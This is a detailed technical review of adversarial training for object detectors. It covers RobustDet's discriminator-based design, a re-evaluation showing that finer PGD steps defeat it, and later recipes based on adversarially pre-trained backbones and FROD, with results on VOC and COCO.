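On VOC, RobustDet loses 2.1 points of clean accuracy without CFR and 2.7 with it, about a tenth of what MTD and CWAT lose. RobustDet with CFR scored as high under the class-wise attack as MTD did on clean images. The clean-accuracy loss is larger on COCO, at 5.3 points, or 13 per cent of the standard detector's score, compared with 3 per cent on VOC.

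The rows for MTD and CWAT match figures in the 2019 and 2021 papers, so they do not come from one controlled experiment. MTD's VOC row combines two detectors. Its score of 18.2 under the class-wise attack matches the fast version of MTD in the CWAT paper, while the other four scores match Zhang and Wang's original version. The COCO rows match the CWAT paper, where the standard SSD scored 45.1. Measured from that baseline, MTD lost 20.9 points and CWAT lost 21.4, about three more than when measured from the baseline of 42.0. The mismatch therefore makes RobustDet's advantage on clean COCO images look smaller than it was.

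On VOC, the class-wise attack damaged MTD and CWAT the most, but RobustDet scored slightly better under it than under the classification attack, by 0.9 points without CFR and 2.1 with it. The class-wise attack may have failed to find the worst images for RobustDet, or RobustDet may really respond differently to it than MTD and CWAT do.

The small loss of accuracy on clean images was spread fairly evenly over the classes. In the supplement, Dong and colleagues report that accuracy on cows fell 3.1 points under RobustDet, compared with 45.1 under MTD. The largest drops were 5.0 points for birds and 4.2 for bottles, while accuracy on buses rose 0.3 points. RobustDet was also more confident in its boxes on clean images, with a typical confidence of about 0.95, against 0.7 for MTD.

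The supplement also reports tests of the design on two other detectors, apparently on VOC. With Faster R-CNN, clean AP50 fell from 69.9 to 67.9, and AP50 under the classification attack rose from 1.9 to 26.5. With YOLOX, clean AP50 fell from 83.6 to 79.5, and AP50 under the same attack rose from 2.8 to 32.3. MTD lowered clean AP50 by 16.2 and 19.4 points on the same detectors and was less robust on both.

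### Which parts made the difference

Dong and colleagues removed one loss at a time and retested the detector on VOC.

| Version | Clean images | Classification attack | Localization attack | Class-wise attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| RobustDet without the discriminator loss | 74.9 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 51.8 |
| RobustDet with CFR | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |
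| RobustDet with CFR but no reconstruction loss | 74.6 | 27.5 | 41.8 | 28.6 | 55.9 |

The discriminator loss added 4.2 points under the classification attack and 4.5 under the class-wise attack, but only 0.5 on clean images. Even without it, adversarial training lowered the clean score by only 2.6 points. The detection loss also sends gradients to the discriminator, so it may have taught the discriminator to separate clean from adversarial images, or something other than this separation may have kept the clean score high. Dong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator confuses clean and adversarial images more easily without its own loss, but they do not report the weights the discriminator produced.

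A control that trained an ordinary SSD, or a RobustDet with fixed equal weights, on the same images as RobustDet could distinguish between these explanations. MTD is a poor substitute because it trains only on adversarial images, made with a one-step attack. RobustDet's triplet loss requires both clean and adversarial images in every batch, and its training attack takes 20 steps. Mixed batches had already recovered some clean accuracy for the classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues, so these differences could explain some of the gap between MTD and RobustDet.

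The reconstruction loss had a larger effect. On VOC, CFR raised the scores under attack by 3.9 to 5.6 points and lowered the clean score by 0.6. (The paper's text gives the smallest gain as 4.1, which does not match its table.) Without the reconstruction loss, the detector scored 14 points lower under the classification attack than the version with no CFR, so random features and the $L_{\text{kld}}$ term alone made it easier to attack. Against DAG, however, most of CFR's gain remained without the reconstruction loss.

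The gain from CFR also depended on the module's position in the backbone. In the supplement, Dong and colleagues moved it one block earlier or later, and the score under the classification attack was 41.8 or 42.6, hardly better than without CFR. The effect also varied by class. At its usual position, CFR raised the score for cats under that attack from 44.7 to 62.7 but lowered the score for boats from 38.7 to 27.4.

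On COCO, CFR lowered every score, including the score under DAG, which fell by 8 points. Dong and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16, which they think lacks the capacity to reconstruct images from so many classes. They tested this on a subset of COCO with VOC's 20 classes. There, CFR raised the scores under the classification and localization attacks by 0.8 and 0.6 points but lowered the clean score by 1.6. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is thin. Without CFR, clean AP50 was only 13.3 on the subset, compared with 36.7 on all 80 classes, and they do not explain the difference.

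They also repeated both measurements of the conflict on RobustDet. In the loss-change test, training on one kind of image changed the loss on the other by less than 0.1 on average, while clean training still lowered the loss on other clean images. The layer-by-layer gradients of clean and adversarial images were almost orthogonal. The derivation predicts this for any detector whose discriminator gives the two kinds very different weights. The measurement therefore supports the claim that RobustDet separates the gradients, but it is not independent evidence of robustness.

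### Size and running time

Dong and colleagues report in the supplement that RobustDet took 18 hours to reach a loss similar to MTD's, while MTD took 44, but that RobustDet needed slightly more memory. They don't give a parameter count or detection speed.

Dynamic convolution in general gives a rough idea of the extra memory and computation RobustDet needs. Using $M$ kernels multiplies the number of weights in a layer by $M$. A VGG-16 layer with 3 × 3 kernels and 512 input and output channels has about 2.4 million weights, so four kernels would need 9.4 million. Computation grows much less, because the layer combines the kernels into one before sliding it over the image. Chen and colleagues found that four kernels per layer increased the multiplications in a small classifier from 300.0 to 312.9 million per image, or about 4 per cent. RobustDet must also run its discriminator on every image.

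### When the discriminator is wrong

Dong and colleagues acknowledged that an attack may also make the discriminator output the wrong weights. The detector would then build the wrong kernels, which they wrote "will be a disaster for the model". They added the discriminator loss for this reason, hoping that a wide margin between the two sets of weights would make such an attack harder.

Dynamic kernels work badly with the wrong weights. When Chen and colleagues processed each clean ImageNet image with the weights computed for another, their classifier's accuracy fell from 69.4 to 27.3 per cent.

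The dangerous mistake for RobustDet is to give an adversarial image the weights meant for clean images. In the two-kernel example, gradients from adversarial images are multiplied by 0.05 before they reach the kernel that dominates on clean images, so adversarial training has little effect on it. If an attacker gets the discriminator to assign the weights (0.95, 0.05) to an adversarial image, the detector may behave much like a standard SSD, which scored 1.8 under the classification attack. Sharper separation reduces the gradient conflict further but leaves less protection in the clean kernel if the discriminator makes this mistake.

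## The re-evaluation that removed RobustDet's reported robustness

Li and colleagues retested RobustDet in their study of backbones, first posted in May 2023 and revised by February 2025. They used the code and trained model that Dong and colleagues had released. They kept the perturbation budget of 8 and the 20 PGD steps, and changed only the step size, from 8 to 2. Under the classification attack, RobustDet's AP50 was 0.7, whereas Dong and colleagues had reported 41.5.

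All the detectors in the table are SSDs on VOC. RobustDet's drop in clean accuracy is relative to 77.5, the standard SSD's score in the 2022 paper, and the other drops are relative to 76.2.

| Detector | Clean images | Clean cost | Classification attack | Localization attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 76.2 | – | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
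| MTD | 55.3 | 20.9 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| RobustDet, 2022 report | 75.4 | 2.1 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| RobustDet, retest | 75.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

RobustDet did slightly worse than the undefended SSD under all three attacks. The differences are at most 1.4 points and the two detectors come from different research groups, so the safer conclusion is that neither has any useful robustness. The other three methods still score about 20 under the classification attack, so the finer attack does not break every detector. They also lose 21 to 22 points on clean images, ten times as much as RobustDet.

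The retest also explains an odd result from 2022, in which RobustDet did better under the class-wise attack than under the classification attack. Its retest score of 1.0 suggests that the original class-wise attack had failed to find the damaging images.

### How smaller steps get past the discriminator

Steps of 8 allow only three values per pixel, against nine for steps of 2. Three values still permit an enormous number of different images, but the coarse attack hardly ever tries a faintly altered one. Its first step moves nearly every pixel by the full budget. A pixel returns to its clean value only if its gradient changes sign, and the next step then moves it away again. For the average change to fall to 2 grey levels, three quarters of the pixels would have to be back at their clean values at the same moment.

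Li and colleagues examined RobustDet's design and concluded that its discriminator worked only on large perturbations, and that several small updates could easily bypass it. They give no measurements of the discriminator's output to support this, but it fits what is known about the training. Dong and colleagues followed the attack settings of MTD and CWAT in both training and testing. According to Li and colleagues, the earlier tests used steps as large as the perturbation budget. If the training attack did too, the discriminator learned to separate clean images from heavily altered ones and was trained on few images in between.

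A perturbation budget of 2 is enough to break an ordinary SSD. After one PGD step of size 2, RobustDet may still give the image the weights it uses for clean images, in which case PGD is attacking kernels that behave much like those of an ordinary SSD.

This does not fully explain the result, because 20 steps of 2 are enough to move a pixel to the edge of the budget. If the discriminator measured only the size of the change, it might still recognise the final image as adversarial. The gradient probably prevents this. When the discriminator begins to switch to the kernels for adversarial images, the detector's loss falls. PGD raises the loss by following the gradient of the whole model, including the discriminator, so it moves pixels in directions that keep the weights for clean images in place. Steps of 2 are small enough to make these corrections, but a step of 8 overshoots.

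Once the coarse attack has overshot, it may also have trouble correcting the overshoot. Networks usually use a softmax function to produce weights that add up to 1. For two weights $p$ and $1-p$, the slope of the softmax is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the weights are equal but only about 0.02 when they are 0.98 and 0.02. The margin in RobustDet's discriminator loss pushes the weights towards these extremes. An attack that starts from confidently recognised images would then get little information about how to change the discriminator's output, and would use most of its steps on the kernels that adversarial training had made robust.

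Dong and colleagues tested RobustDet with FGSM and with 5, 10 and 20 PGD steps, and took the results as evidence that it generalises to attacks unlike those in training. But if every step is as large as the budget, extra steps only continue the same coarse search. Li and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.8, 2, 4 and 8 and found 2 the most damaging. With steps of 0.8, a pixel needs ten of the 20 steps to reach the edge of the budget, compared with four for steps of 2.

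Repeating the original coarse attack with a budget of 2 would test this account with little computation. Every image within that budget is also within a budget of 8, so a detector cannot truly be more robust at 8 than at 2. If RobustDet scored lower at the smaller budget, the 2022 attack must have failed to find more damaging images within its budget of 8.

### What the low clean cost was buying

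The re-evaluation confirms the risk in RobustDet's design. Adversarial training barely changes the kernels used for clean images, so when the discriminator misclassifies an adversarial image as clean, the detector is little more robust than an ordinary SSD.

This also changes the meaning of RobustDet's 2.1-point loss in clean accuracy. It now looks as if clean images were passing through a nearly standard detector, which would explain the small loss. In 2022, the result suggested that RobustDet had escaped most of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The figure is correct, but it describes a detector without robustness, so it isn't comparable to the 21- or 22-point losses of the other methods.

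RobustDet separates the gradients only when the discriminator gives clean and adversarial images different weights, so Dong and colleagues' finding of nearly orthogonal gradients also probably holds only for adversarial images that the discriminator recognises. Gradients from the images that defeat the detector would update the kernels used for clean images.

The 2022 comparisons between versions of RobustDet are hard to use for the same reason. The discriminator loss and the reconstruction module raised the scores under attacks that missed the detector's main weakness, so the gains may reflect resistance to coarse attack steps more than robustness within the perturbation budget.

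### How far the retest reaches

Li and colleagues attacked one trained model on one dataset. Its clean score of 75.4 matches the version without the reconstruction module rather than the version with it, which scored 74.8. The module might add some protection, since it trains the network to extract similar features from a clean image and its adversarial version. However, it was trained alongside the same kind of discriminator, and nobody appears to have tested it with smaller attack steps. Nobody has published a retest of the COCO models or of the Faster R-CNN and YOLOX versions in Dong and colleagues' supplement, and Li and colleagues did not repeat the DAG attack.

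Even so, the main finding is fairly secure for the model tested. The re-evaluation used the original code and weights, and a single change to the attack lowered the score by about 41 points under each of the three attacks. A defence is supposed to resist every image within the perturbation budget, so one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. The scores of about 20 for MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training are therefore only upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them.

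As of October 2026 there seems to be no published reply and no second retest. The code page of Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) explains how to train and test RobustDet but does not mention the finding. At least one recent paper, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), still relies on the original figures. It states that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and adversarial images, and its main criticism is that RobustDet still loses at least 20 points under attack, compared with the 71.5 to 74.7 points lost in the retest.

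Image-dependent kernels could still work, even though this model failed. If a discriminator reliably recognised every change larger than 2 grey levels, the clean kernels would need robustness only at a budget of 2. The classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues lost far less clean accuracy when trained for robustness at 2 than at 8. Such reliability is hard to achieve because the attacker can use the full budget of 8 to make the discriminator misclassify a large change as a small one. Training on finer attacks might help, but the gradient conflict would return if this training made the discriminator give clean and adversarial images more similar weights.

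### Testing a design with a discriminator

Defences for classifiers had already failed in this way. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, described a common cause. A defence can deprive the attacker of useful gradients, so that the attack fails to find adversarial images that still exist within the budget. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no hand-picked settings such as a step size. Li and colleagues followed that paper in choosing steps of a quarter of the budget. They did not run AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks apply only to classifiers.

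Li and colleagues found another likely overestimate of robustness in panoptic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel and separating the individual objects. A previously published attack had lowered an undefended model's quality score to 12.3, and their attack lowered it to 1.5. An adversarially trained model from the same work as the earlier attack may therefore be less robust than it appeared, but they could not check because the model had not been released.

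A standard set of attacks is not always enough to test a defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52 per cent of attempts against a CIFAR-100 classifier, while an attack designed for that classifier's defence, using only existing techniques, succeeded on more than 85 per cent. The paper also recommends saving the finished adversarial images and running them through the original defence with a separate program, to guard against errors in the attack code.

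For a network with a discriminator, the attack must at least use gradients through the discriminator as well as the rest of the model. All of Li and colleagues' attacks do this, and it was enough to break RobustDet. A design that survives them should also face an attack that aims at the discriminator directly, for example

$$\max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y, b\big) - \lambda\, \text{JS}\big(D(x+\delta), D(x)\big).$$

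The first term makes the detector fail. The second penalises any change in the discriminator's output, so the attack looks for harmful images that still receive the clean weights. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary attack on the detection loss. The tester should try several values of $\lambda$, because too large a penalty leaves the attack little freedom to harm the detector.

A simpler diagnostic is to fix the kernels at their clean weights and run PGD on the resulting detector, which shows how much robustness is left if the discriminator fails completely. A high score would mean that the design does not depend on the discriminator. If the score is near zero, the claimed robustness depends entirely on the discriminator, and the developers need to show that it withstands attacks aimed at it. They should report the discriminator's output on attacked images, and vary the step size and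 budget of the attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) likewise treats attackers with full knowledge of the defence as a serious problem for networks that detect adversarial images.

Chen and colleagues' 2026 defence shows why the direct attack matters. They run an object detector beside a second network that outlines each object, and flag an image as attacked when the two disagree too much. They tested a joint attack that raises the sum of the two networks' losses, and their method still flagged the images. But that attack's objective doesn't reward making the networks agree on the same wrong objects, which is what an informed attacker would try. Their method is also worse at detecting weaker perturbations. A perturbation budget of 4 already reduced one of their detectors from 30.2 to 18.7 AP, so faint changes could again be the attacker's best option.

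### A classifier that chooses between two networks

*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses a discriminator in a classifier, and does so more drastically than RobustDet. The network divides an image's features into three groups: robust features that an attack should not change, fragile features that it can reverse, and features that indicate whether the image is clean or adversarial. The discriminator uses the third group to send images it classifies as clean to a normally trained classifier and the rest to the robust one.

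On CIFAR-10 the discriminator recognised 99.86 per cent of adversarial images and every clean one. Sending clean images to the normal classifier raised clean accuracy from 83.52 to 96.20 per cent, the same as the undefended network. Accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 57.97 to 57.88 per cent. A drop of about this size would be expected if the normal classifier got every missed adversarial image wrong, since 99.86 per cent of 57.97 is 57.89.

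Wang and colleagues describe no attack that targets the discriminator and both classifiers together, so those numbers do not show how the combined system would fare against one. In their checks for obfuscated gradients, accuracy fell only from 58.38 to 57.82 per cent as the attack went from 10 to 100 steps, and attacks without access to the model's gradients did much less damage. But the 57.97 per cent in these checks is the robust classifier's score before they added the switch, so the checks provide little evidence about the switch.

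Their training appears to have been better suited to the problem than RobustDet's. They used step sizes between 2 and 4 and varied the number of steps, so the discriminator was trained on finer attacks. But the training budgets were between 8 and 12, so it may still miss faint perturbations.

Fooling the discriminator would sharply reduce accuracy, because the normal classifier scored 0 under PGD. If an attacker could pass off a share $q$ of the images as clean, regardless of whether the robust classifier would have got them right, accuracy under attack would be about $57.97 \times (1-q)$ per cent. Ordinary adversarial training scored 45.57 per cent in the same experiments, so the combined system would do worse than that once the attacker fooled the discriminator on about 21 per cent of images.

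## Adversarially pre-trained backbones and better training recipes, 2023 to 2026

Li and colleagues retested older detectors and also proposed a training recipe that roughly halves a robust Faster R-CNN's loss of clean accuracy, from 21.9 to 10.7 points, while making the detector harder to attack. The recipe changes the network's initial weights and the learning rate of each part. It leaves the detector's architecture unchanged and uses no discriminator or separate kernels.

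### Starting from a robust classifier

MTD, CWAT and RobustDet all used backbones trained on clean ImageNet images, so adversarial training began only with the detection images. Li and colleagues argued that a backbone trained on clean images has no robustness to pass on, and that detection datasets are small for adversarial training, which needs a lot of data. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, nearly 80 times as many as VOC.

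Their recipe moves most of the adversarial learning to ImageNet:

1. Take a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier, that Salman and colleagues had released in 2020.
2. Attach an ordinary detection head and train the whole detector adversarially on the detection images.
3. Set the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the head's, so that the backbone keeps most of what it learned on ImageNet.

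They also replaced the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients. Adversarially training a backbone on ImageNet takes three or four times as long as normal training, but a developer can download a pre-trained one instead.

### How free adversarial training reuses gradients

To keep the second stage cheap, Li and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, a method that Shafahi and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2019. With ten-step PGD, the trainer makes ten passes through the network to build an adversarial image and an eleventh to update the weights. The first ten passes could also supply gradients for the weights, but PGD training does not use them. Free adversarial training uses every pass for both purposes. For each batch of images $x$, the trainer does the following:

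1. Add the current change $\delta$ to the images and run one forward and backward pass.
2. Update the detector's weights with the weight gradient from that pass.
3. Update the change with the pixel gradient from the same pass:
$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}}),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big).$$
4. Repeat on the same batch until the detector has made $m$ updates, then move to the next batch and keep $\delta$.

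The replay parameter $m$ is the number of times in a row the detector trains on each batch. To keep the total number of updates constant, the trainer divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$. With 24 epochs and $m = 4$, the detector goes through the whole dataset six times and trains on each batch four times in a row. The total computation is close to that of normal training.

The attack in this loop starts weak on each batch because the change left over from the previous batch was computed for other images and acts much like random noise on the new ones. Suppose the budget is 8, the leftover change at some pixel is +8, and the gradient there is negative. The next step only returns the pixel to its clean value, and the step after that takes it to −8. This should happen at about half the pixels. The first update on a batch therefore uses noisy images, the second uses images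 with about half the pixels attacked, and later updates use images attacked at close to full strength.

### Results on VOC

The table gives AP50 on VOC at a budget of 8, under PGD with 20 steps of 2.

| Detector and training | Clean images | Clean cost | Classification attack | Localization attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 80.4 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
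| Faster R-CNN, plain adversarial, old recipe | 58.5 | 21.9 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain adversarial, new recipe | 69.7 | 10.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, MTD, new recipe | 70.0 | 10.4 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, CWAT, new recipe | 69.0 | 11.4 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |
| SSD, standard | 76.2 | – | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD, plain adversarial, old recipe | 54.8 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
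| SSD, plain adversarial, new recipe | 58.2 | 18.0 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 24.7 |

For Faster R-CNN, the new recipe raises clean AP50 by 11.2 points and AP50 under the classification attack by 13.2. The choice of training attack, the main subject of research from 2019 to 2021, now changes results by at most 1.4 points in any column.

SSD gains only 3.4 points on clean images. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain for Faster R-CNN to its higher input resolution. This is plausible, since objects in a 300 × 300 pixel street scene are much smaller than those in a typical ImageNet photograph, but the two detectors differ in other ways.

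Detectors trained with these coarse steps remained robust to the finer attack used in the tests. Coarse training steps alone therefore can't explain RobustDet's collapse, which fits the view that its discriminator was the weak point.

### Where the improvement comes from

Li and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time on Faster R-CNN. Switching to the robust backbone raised clean AP50 from 58.5 to 64.7 and AP50 under the classification attack from 19.0 to 29.0. Lowering the backbone's learning rate to a tenth then raised the scores to 67.9 and 31.1, and changing the optimizer to AdamW raised them to 69.7 and 32.2. The robust backbone accounts for more than half of the total clean gain and about three quarters of the gain under attack.

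This comparison probably understates the robust backbone's value, because the old recipe starts from a complete detector that already works on clean VOC images, while the new one starts with an untrained head. When Li and colleagues started from an ordinary ImageNet backbone and an untrained head, clean AP50 was 44.6, 20.1 points lower than with the robust backbone and the same optimizer and learning rate.

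The backbone's learning rate matters a great deal with AdamW:

| Backbone learning rate, relative to the head | Clean images | Classification attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| 0.01 | 67.5 | 30.8 |
| 0.05 | 69.0 | 31.1 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 0.2 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 54.2 | 21.2 |

At the full learning rate, the robust backbone offers little benefit. With AdamW, a detector that started from clean VOC training scored the same 54.2 on clean images, and 20.0 under attack. Fast updates evidently erase what the backbone learned on ImageNet, even though the detection training is itself adversarial.

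Even with a frozen backbone, which learns nothing from the detection images, the detector scores 6.0 points higher on clean images and 11.0 points higher under attack than the one trained with the old recipe. ImageNet pre-training can therefore provide most of what a robust detector needs from its backbone. Training the backbone on VOC as well adds about 5 points of clean AP50.

Longer training on VOC does not make up for the shortage of images. Li and colleagues trained detectors with clean-trained backbones for up to ten times as long, and robustness levelled off far below that of the new recipe. This supports the explanation that a shortage of data causes part of the clean cost. Doubling the new recipe's schedule to 48 epochs also did little. Only the clean score rose, by 0.4 points, and the score under the classification attack fell by 1.0, though Li and colleagues call the result a modest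 gain.

### The trade-off that remains

Varying the replay parameter shows how much clean accuracy detectors lose in gaining the remaining robustness. All the detectors below are Faster R-CNNs with the robust backbone, and the last one is trained with ten-step PGD instead of the free method.

| Training | Clean images | Clean cost | Classification attack | Localization attack | Class-wise attack |
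|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 75.7 | 4.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Free, m = 4 | 69.7 | 10.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Free, m = 6 | 64.7 | 15.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Ten-step PGD | 68.9 | 11.5 | 32.4 | 51.3 | 34.6 |

Increasing $m$ from 2 to 4 lowers accuracy on clean images by 6.0 points and raises it under the classification attack by 6.5 points. According to the description above, training never reaches a full-strength attack with $m = 2$, but does in about half of the updates with $m = 4$. That would explain why the detector keeps more clean accuracy and gains less robustness with $m = 2$.

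$m = 6$ is worse than $m = 4$ in every column, so it isn't part of the same trade-off. One possible reason is that the detector sees less varied data, because it goes through the dataset only four times and trains on each batch six times in a row.

Li and colleagues chose $m = 4$ because it scored best under attack. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer $m = 2$. If AP on a mix of clean and attacked images were the weighted average of the two scores, $m = 4$ would score higher only when attackers had altered more than 48 per cent of the images. The detector trained with $m = 2$ also beats the old recipe by 17.2 points on clean images and by 6.7 under the classification attack. It loses 4.7 points of clean AP, not far from the 2.1 that RobustDet loses, and unlike RobustDet it resists the finer attack.

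Training with ten-step PGD gives almost the same scores as the free method with $m = 4$, but takes about eleven times as many passes. (Li and colleagues put its training compute at "20×", apparently in units of the standard 12-epoch schedule; their own training takes two such units.) The thoroughness of the training attack was therefore not what limited these detectors.

### COCO and newer detectors

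On COCO, Li and colleagues used a budget of 4 and added two newer designs, FCOS and DN-DETR. FCOS is a one-stage detector that predicts boxes at each location without default boxes. DN-DETR uses a transformer, a network built on attention between parts of its input, to output a set of objects. Each cell lists AP50 on clean images, then AP50 under the classification attack.

| Detector | Standard, ResNet-50 | Old recipe, ResNet-50 | New recipe, ResNet-50 | New recipe, ConvNeXt-T |
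|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With ResNet-50, the new recipe reduces the loss of clean accuracy from 21.0 to 12.9 points for Faster R-CNN, from 25.3 to 14.3 for FCOS and from 17.1 to 12.8 for DN-DETR. With ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone with a similar number of parameters, Faster R-CNN scores 6.8 points below a normally trained detector with ResNet-50, which scores 62.2. The comparison doesn't include a normally trained detector with ConvNeXt-T, which would probably score higher than 62.2, so the loss with this backbone is unknown and likely larger than 6.8 points.

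The new recipe improves detection of large objects most. For Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, clean COCO AP on large objects rose from 31.9 with the old recipe to 40.7 with the new one, while on small objects it rose only from 13.1 to 15.0. Clean AP is still lower than with standard training, by 38 per cent on small objects and 23 per cent on large ones. ImageNet photographs usually show one large object, so a backbone trained on them may do little to help a detector find small ones. This could also explain SSD's small gain on VOC.

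Small objects also remain the easiest to attack. Under the classification attack, all three detectors with ResNet-50 scored only about 5 or 6 COCO AP on small objects. Li and colleagues found that the attack mostly made detectors miss objects or report objects where there was only background.

### Backbones matter more than heads

The three detectors have very different heads, but with the robust ResNet-50 their AP50 under the classification attack differs by at most 2.5 points. Changing the backbone to ConvNeXt-T raises AP50 under this attack by 4.3 to 6.9 points. Li and colleagues concluded that the backbone matters more than the head for robustness.

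The quality of the pre-training matters as well as the architecture. Li and colleagues compared two versions of ConvNeXt-T from different research groups, which reached 44.4 and 48.8 per cent robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. With the more robust version, Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 rose from 52.9 to 55.4 and its AP50 under the classification attack rose from 29.8 to 32.4. FCOS and DN-DETR also improved on both measures, so in these tests a more robust classifier did not reduce the detector's clean accuracy.

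Results from transferred attacks support the same conclusion. Adversarial images computed against one detector did more damage to another with the same backbone than to one with a different backbone and the same type of head.

Li and colleagues also used the finding to redesign the detectors, adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and making the heads smaller. Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 rose from 55.4 to 56.5, and its AP50 under the classification attack rose from 32.4 to 33.3. It also ran slightly faster and had 15 per cent fewer parameters. The other two detectors showed similarly small improvements.

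Li and colleagues propose error amplification as the explanation, meaning that a small disturbance in the pixels grows as it passes through the layers of a network. If the early layers suppress the disturbance, the later layers receive nearly normal features. Adversarially training the later layers does not help much when the early layers have already amplified it.

They tested this on a ResNet-50 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, which they divided by depth into two parts with about the same number of parameters. They trained one part adversarially and froze the other:

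| Part trained adversarially | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 80.64 | 38.56 |
| Deep | 76.22 | 9.88 |

Training the shallow part gave better results on both measures, as the explanation predicts. However, the shallow part must have contained about four fifths of the layers, because over half of a ResNet-50's parameters are in its last nine convolutional layers. Both parts belong to the backbone, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about detection heads.

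Error amplification is consistent with a measurement by Dong and colleagues, who found that clean and adversarial gradients opposed each other in the first few layers of an SSD. The new recipe trains those layers mostly on ImageNet and then updates them slowly. This might avoid some of the conflict, but nobody appears to have measured gradient entanglement in a detector trained this way.

The recipe's main practical limit is the supply of robust backbones. *PBCAT* (2025), which trains detectors against visible patches, uses the same ResNet-50 and treats an adversarially pre-trained backbone as necessary for success. It notes that current YOLO detectors have custom backbones with no robust versions available, so their developers would have to do the ImageNet training themselves. In its tests on COCO, Li and colleagues' recipe raised AP50 under a patch attack from 18.4 to 30.7, even though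 it trains only on small changes to the whole image. Adding patches to the training raised AP50 to 37.8 and increased the training time for Faster R-CNN from 34 to 44 hours.

### FROD: robustness with little or no adversarial training

Awais, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *FROD*, also began with robust classifiers, but found that almost no robustness survives when the detector is then trained on clean images with the usual settings. They put a robust ResNet-50 into RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, and trained it normally on VOC. AP50 under a ten-step classification attack was 0.6, against 0.01 with an ordinary backbone, while clean AP50 fell from 64.8 to 59.6.

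Awais and colleagues preserved much more of the backbone's robustness with two changes. First, they retrained at most one of its four blocks of layers instead of the usual three, which kept the most robustness. Retraining more blocks raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Second, they let batch normalization update its statistics on the detection images, where detectors normally keep the values from ImageNet. This second change alone raised clean AP50 from 64.1 to 67.1 and AP50 under attack from 10.2 to 20.3. The result, FROD, takes no longer to train than an ordinary detector.

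A second version, FROD-DAT, adds two components. An imitation loss compares the backbone being trained, $f_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the robust original, $f_{\theta'}$, after each block $l$:

$$L_{\text{imi}} = \sum_{l} \big| f^{\,l}_{\theta}(x) - f^{\,l}_{\theta'}(x) \big|_p .$$

It lets the backbone adapt to detection but penalises drift from the robust features. The other component, delayed adversarial training, trains the detector on clean images for 30 epochs and then on single-step adversarial images for the last 20. Starting adversarial training later, up to epoch 35, gave more robustness than starting it early, though the gain after epoch 30 was slight. Training took 1.91 times as long as normal.

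The scores below are AP50 at a budget of 8, on clean images and then under the ten-step classification attack.

| Dataset and detector | FROD | FROD-DAT |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, RetinaNet | 67.1 / 20.2 | 64.8 / 25.2 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 69.6 / 16.9 | 66.9 / 25.0 |
| COCO | 41.5 / 12.1 | 35.6 / 15.3 |

On RetinaNet, delayed adversarial training gains 5.0 points under attack but loses 2.3 points of clean AP50. The imitation loss may contribute little to this result. Awais and colleagues varied its weight from 0.1 to 1 and the scores barely changed, but they report no test without it.

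FROD's loss of clean accuracy is hard to determine. Awais and colleagues compare it with a standard detector that scores 75.2, which would put the loss at 8.1 points for FROD and 10.4 for FROD-DAT. Their table presents that figure and those for MTD and CWAT as RetinaNet results, but they match the scores that Chen and colleagues reported for SSD in 2021. In Awais and colleagues' own experiments, a RetinaNet with an ordinary backbone scored 64.8 on clean images, lower than FROD. The comparison lacks a well-trained RetinaNet baseline and the settings differ, so this result doesn't show that FROD became robust without losing clean accuracy.

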